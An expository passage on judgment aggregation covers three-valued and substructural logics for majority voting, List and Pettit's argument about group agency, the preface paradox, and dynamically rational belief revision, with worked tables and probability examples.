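Three-valued logics add a value between true and false, which a group can use for questions it leaves open. List and colleagues show how one of them, Strong Kleene logic, arises from voting. A simple proposition is true if everyone accepts it, false if everyone rejects it, and otherwise neither. Fixed rules then determine the values of compound propositions. For example, a conjunction is true if both parts are true, false if either is false, and otherwise neither.

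In the standard profile, p, q and "p and q" are all neither true nor false. The same is true of "p or not p", although every judge accepts it. The method violates independence, as the premise-based procedure does. If a majority instead of the whole group settled the simple propositions, an odd-sized group would leave none of them open, and the rules would give the same results as the premise-based procedure.

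Kovač (2012) designs three-valued logics for collective decisions. One is a majority logic that leaves the discursive dilemma undecided, and others are for vetoes, consensus and sequential voting. An inference is valid if the value of the conclusion is never lower than the lowest value among the premises. The inference from p and q to their conjunction is therefore invalid if p and q are true but the conjunction is undecided.

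Under the same definition, an undecided value can block two classical principles. If p is undecided, the Strong Kleene rules make ¬p and "p or ¬p" undecided too. A false proposition then does not follow from p and ¬p, since its value is lower than theirs, and "p or ¬p" does not follow from a true premise. Kovač therefore describes several of these logics as both paraconsistent and *paracomplete* (excluded middle fails).

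Like a high quota, leaving the dilemma undecided may leave the court without an answer it needs. The court also has to choose which question to leave open, and it cannot use the vote counts to decide, because p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each have two votes.

The table lists the logics by whether majority verdicts are always consistent, with the main classical inference or principle that each gives up.

| Logic | Are majority verdicts always consistent? | What the logic gives up |
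|---|---|---|
| Classical logic and its extensions | no | nothing |
| Intuitionistic and Gödel–Dummett logic | no | excluded middle |
| Affine logic | no, even for additive formulas | using a premise more than once |
| Full linear logic | no | adding or reusing premises |
| Lambek calculus | no | adding, reusing or reordering premises |
| Full relevant logic R | no | adding unused premises |
| Logic of bunched implications | no, even for additive formulas | adding unused premises in general |
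| Additive linear logic | yes | inferring p & q from p and q |
| Additive part of R | yes | inferring p & q from p and q |
| Additive part of the basic uninorm logic | yes | inferring p & q from p and q |
| Discussive logic with ordinary connectives | yes, in that no proposition follows along with its negation | inferring p ∧ q from p and q |
| Kovač's three-valued majority logic | the dilemma stays undecided | excluded middle, and inferring anything from a contradiction |

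## Can a group governed by majority vote be a rational agent?

If a court as a whole can have a duty that none of its judges has, the court must be an agent in its own right. List and Pettit believe that some groups are such agents, but they deny that a group can be one if it simply adopts the majority view on every question. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent needs consistent attitudes.
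2. Majority rule cannot guarantee consistent attitudes when a group judges logically connected propositions.
3. A group that is an agent must therefore be prepared to depart from its members' majority view on some propositions.

List and Pettit develop this argument in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Pettit gives an earlier version in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), which explains why a group would need to be consistent.

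### Purposes and past commitments

Pettit's argument concerns groups with a purpose, such as political parties, trade unions and firms. Contradictory majority opinions can be harmless among people who merely live in the same postal district, because they have nothing to do together. But the members of a purposeful group have to judge what opportunities they have and how best to use them, and over time these judgements form a record. Sooner or later a question comes up that has only one answer consistent with the record. If the members settle it by a fresh majority vote, the result may contradict the group's earlier judgements.

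Members of a group often support the same decision for different reasons and never vote on those reasons. The group can still contradict itself, because its past decisions can serve as premises for later ones. For example, the party's votes on tax and defence limit what else it can spend. This answers the doubt about the second premise. Pettit thinks a party that tolerated such contradictions would become "a laughing-stock". It can occasionally revise an old commitment, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on it.

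Pettit requires an agent to have *rational unity*, meaning that its attitudes respond to reasons within feasible limits. If it believes p and learns that p implies q, it must come to believe q or give up one of those two beliefs. If it wants something and believes an action will bring it about, it must tend to take that action, other things being equal.

The pressure for a group to be consistent can come from individuals. Members want the group to achieve its purpose, and outsiders will not deal with a group whose commitments conflict. The argument therefore need not be circular, even if only a group that is already an agent has any reason to care about contradicting itself.

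### Can inconsistent beliefs be rational?

The preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, casts doubt on the first premise. An author has good grounds for every claim in a long book and believes each of them, but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable in holding them all. Perhaps a court can also be reasonable in accepting p, q and ¬(p ∧ q).

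Suppose the book makes 200 claims, and the author is 99 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the author can be confident in each claim and still be about 87 per cent sure that the book contains an error.

The court cannot explain its position in the same way, because its inconsistent set is so small. At least one member of any inconsistent set must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. In a set of k propositions, at least one therefore has a probability of being true of at most (k − 1)/k. For the 200 claims and the preface, this limit is 200/201, or over 99 per cent. For the court it is only two thirds, the same fraction that appeared in Dietrich and List's formula for a safe quota. A person could share the court's three views only by believing something they thought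 no more than two-thirds likely to be true.

This difference matters when beliefs guide action. Suppose the court will risk £3 to win £1 on any proposition it accepts, which is a good bet if the proposition is more than 75 per cent likely.

| What is true | Bet on p | Bet on q | Bet on ¬(p ∧ q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both p and q | +£1 | +£1 | −£3 | −£1 |
| only p | +£1 | −£3 | +£1 | −£1 |
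| only q | −£3 | +£1 | +£1 | −£1 |
| neither | −£3 | −£3 | +£1 | −£5 |

The court loses money whatever the facts are. An author who placed the same bets on all 200 claims and on the preface would profit unless more than 50 of the claims were false.

The court could avoid the loss by using vote shares as degrees of belief. It would then be only two-thirds confident of each proposition and would refuse all three bets. But vote shares measure how many judges agree, not how strong the evidence is. If all three judges think p is 51 per cent likely and vote for it, its vote share is 100 per cent. A court that refused to act on two votes out of three would also no longer be following majority rule.

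The author and the court also differ in their reasons. The author can accept both the evidence for each claim in the book and the experience of past mistakes that supports the preface. In the standard profile, the court accepts p and q, but it also accepts ¬(p ∧ q) because judge 2 rejects q and judge 3 rejects p. Its acceptance of ¬(p ∧ q) therefore depends on opinions that it has officially rejected.

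Rational unity doesn't require complete consistency, and the preface paradox is a good reason not to demand it of an agent. But an agent should tend to correct a contradiction that affects what it does. Majority rule has no such tendency, since the same judges with the same opinions will produce the same verdict if they vote again.

### One agent for all the majorities

The second premise assumes classical logic. Majority verdicts are always consistent in additive linear logic, although this may be too weak a standard. Even if the court's views are consistent, they do not yet belong to one agent. With coalition operators, the belief that p belongs to judges 1 and 2 and the belief that q belongs to judges 1 and 3, so each winning coalition is in effect a separate agent. Porello therefore proposes a single corporate agent, G, that has every attitude the group has accepted through some coalition.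 In the standard profile, G believes p, q and ¬(p & q).

G cannot keep the additive axiom for combining beliefs, which would become

B_G φ & B_G ψ ⊸ B_G (φ & ψ).

The axiom was safe for coalitions because it applies only when a single coalition holds both beliefs, and in the standard profile the beliefs in p and q have different subscripts. Replacing both subscripts with G removes this protection. Treating the beliefs of G as established facts, which need no premises, we can reason as follows:

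1. ⊢ B_G p
2. ⊢ B_G q
3. ⊢ B_G p & B_G q (lines 1 and 2 have the same premises, namely none)
4. ⊢ B_G (p & q) (by the additive axiom)

G would then believe both p & q and its negation. An agent keeps a belief after reasoning from it, so a proof can use B_G p and B_G q more than once. Line 3 would not follow if they were separate premises that could each be used only once.

G can keep the multiplicative axiom. For coalitions, this axiom assigns the combined belief to the disjoint union of the two coalitions. Porello stipulates that combining G with anything gives G again, so the axiom becomes

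B_G φ ⊗ B_G ψ ⊸ B_G (φ ⊗ ψ).

From its beliefs in p and q, G can infer p ⊗ q, which is compatible with ¬(p & q). Porello says this axiom is provably harmless but does not give the proof. It is harmless mainly because it only gives G beliefs that already follow in linear logic from its separate verdicts, and those verdicts never yield a contradiction.

The price is that G, like the coalitions, cannot infer p & q from separate verdicts on p and q, even unanimous ones.

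This causes trouble when G has to act. Suppose the law requires a new trial exactly when the confession was coerced (p) and affected the outcome (q). G believes p ⊗ q and ¬(p & q). These formulas are compatible because they describe how the judges' support is distributed. But the law concerns the confession itself, and either p and q are both true of it or they are not. G must order a new trial if it applies the legal rule to p ⊗ q, and refuse one if it applies the rule to p & q. G's beliefs about the confession don't determine which version to use, and if it adopts both, it must both order and refuse a new trial.

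The court therefore has to choose a version. If it orders a new trial, it acts as though ¬(p & q) were false, and if it refuses one, it acts as though p or q were false. Either way, it acts against a view that a majority holds, which is close to what List and Pettit say a group agent must do. Linear logic lets G keep all its majority beliefs, but only by separating some of them from its actions. It also does not protect G from the bets, because each bet depends on a single verdict, so G would accept all three and be certain to lose.

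### Majority attitudes as summaries

Another response is that a majority's attitudes do not belong to any agent. Anthony Quinton defended this view in a 1975–76 article, which Pettit quotes. Quinton held that people who describe the working class as set on resisting laws against trade unions mean only that "all or most industrial workers are so minded". The jurist John Austin had earlier written that groups are subjects "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion".

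On this view, majority attitudes need not be consistent. "The court accepts p" means only that most judges accept p, and different majorities can accept p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) at once. The view fits opinion polls well, as List also thinks.

Pettit objects that Quinton's view leaves no room for group agents. If a majority opinion were enough to create one, the nine Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court would form 502 group agents, one for every set of two or more Justices. Quinton could accept this objection, since his point is that there are no such agents.

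Other philosophers require more than a summary of members' attitudes. Michael Bratman holds that two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because they both do, and both are aware of all this. Such conditions exclude people who merely happen to agree, but Pettit points out that meeting them does not make a group rational. Even if all the members know and accept that the group believes whatever its current majority votes for, the group could still contradict itself.

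The summary view has most difficulty with groups that overrule their majorities. When the firm's three owners vote on the reasons for giving up a pay rise, the firm decides to give it up, although all three oppose doing so. Its decision therefore doesn't summarise any owner's opinion, and to predict it, one must know which premises the firm has accepted and that it reasons from them.

Pettit argues that a group like this behaves as an agent does. It acts on its judgements and goals, and it revises them when reason requires. An agent need not consist of something inherently mental, since the biological material of the human brain is not inherently mental either. Pettit also denies that counting both the firm and its owners is double counting. The firm cannot exist without owners, but it can make a judgement that none of them makes.

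Strategic voting complicates this account. The first owner believes that the danger is serious but can prevent the sacrifice by voting that it is not. The firm would then deny that the danger is serious only because one owner wanted to control the outcome, and anyone who treated the firm as a single reasoner would miss this. But the owner's motive doesn't show that the firm has no judgement, since its official view will still affect what it does and what it can consistently decide later.

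Quinton and Pettit disagree mainly about whether a group becomes an agent when it corrects inconsistencies in its majority views. They disagree less about groups that adopt every majority view. Quinton would call such a group's attitudes summaries of its members' attitudes, and Pettit calls such a group an aggregate, in contrast with the "social integrates" that reason as a group.

### Learning new information

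An agent also has to change its mind in a reasonable way when it learns something. A group can do this by having its members revise their opinions and vote again, or by revising its existing verdict without a new vote. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a voting rule *dynamically rational* if both methods always give the same result. Let F be the rule and let J|φ be the judgement set J after someone has revised it to take account of φ. The requirement is that

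F(J₁|φ, …, Jₙ|φ) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|φ.

Majority rule can fail this test even when every verdict is consistent. Suppose three advisers consider whether carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is above 407 parts per million (p), whether the Arctic ice will melt by 2050 if p is true, and whether it will melt by then (q). The conditional is a claim about what would happen if p were true, so the only inconsistent combination of answers is to accept p and the conditional but reject q. All three advisers reject p and then learn that it is true. Each changes as few of their views as possible and, if there is a choice, keeps their view of the conditional.

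| | p, before | If p then q, before | q, before | p, after | If p then q, after | q, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adviser 2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Adviser 2 accepts the conditional and so has to accept q, which gives q a majority. But if the group revises its original verdict directly, it only has to change its view of p and continues to reject q. If it votes again instead, the group accepts q after learning p, although it denies that p would lead to q.

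Dietrich and List prove that this problem can arise on every agenda that lacks the median property. Raising the quota can make a group consistent, but it does not remove this problem at any level short of unanimity. The theorem covers every method of revision in which people accept what they learn, change nothing if they already accepted it, and keep a complete and consistent judgement set complete and consistent. A more general version covers other rules that satisfy systematicity and a few further conditions, including rules that can produce inconsistent group judgements.

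The theorem allows a group to choose one method and use it every time. If the group always revises its own verdict, it can respond sensibly to new information, but its views may drift away from those of its current majority. It then has a memory and a train of thought of its own, much like the groups Pettit describes. If it always votes again, its views stay close to those of its members, but it may change its mind for no reason that it accepts.

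A majority can avoid the problem when the propositions can be arranged from left to right so that each member accepts an unbroken run of them. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with one particular member. With a suitable method of revision, it still agrees with that member after everyone has learned something.

The premise-based procedure also passes the test if the members and the group both revise their beliefs by first adjusting their views of the premises and then deducing the conclusions. But they then cannot always accept a conclusion they learn directly. A court that learned from a reliable source that the defendant was liable might have to keep denying it, because its views of the premises still implied the opposite.

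The same question arises for groups that average their members' probabilities. Suppose one adviser thinks that a is 80 per cent likely and is sure that b is true if a is. Another thinks that a is 20 per cent likely and is sure that b is false if a is true. If they learn a and then average their probabilities for b, they get 50 per cent. If they average first, they get 50 per cent for a and 40 per cent for "a and b". Learning a then makes the probability of b 40/50, or 80 per cent. The result is higher because averaging first gives more influence to the adviser who thought a more likely.

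*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same result if all members already assign the same probability to whatever they learn. In its example, three people consider whether an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions (a), whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers (b), and whether current tax revenue can meet the costs of ageing (c). They agree about a, c and "a and c", but disagree about b.

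| | a | c | a and c | a and b | a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Person 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Person 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When they learn a, their probabilities for b become 0.60/0.70, 0.50/0.70 and 0.30/0.70, which average about 0.67. Averaging before they learn a gives the same answer, because everyone divides by 0.70. They still agree about how likely c is, so they can learn c next, and both methods then give b a probability of about 0.56. If they learn b, the two methods may give different answers, because the members disagree about how likely b is.
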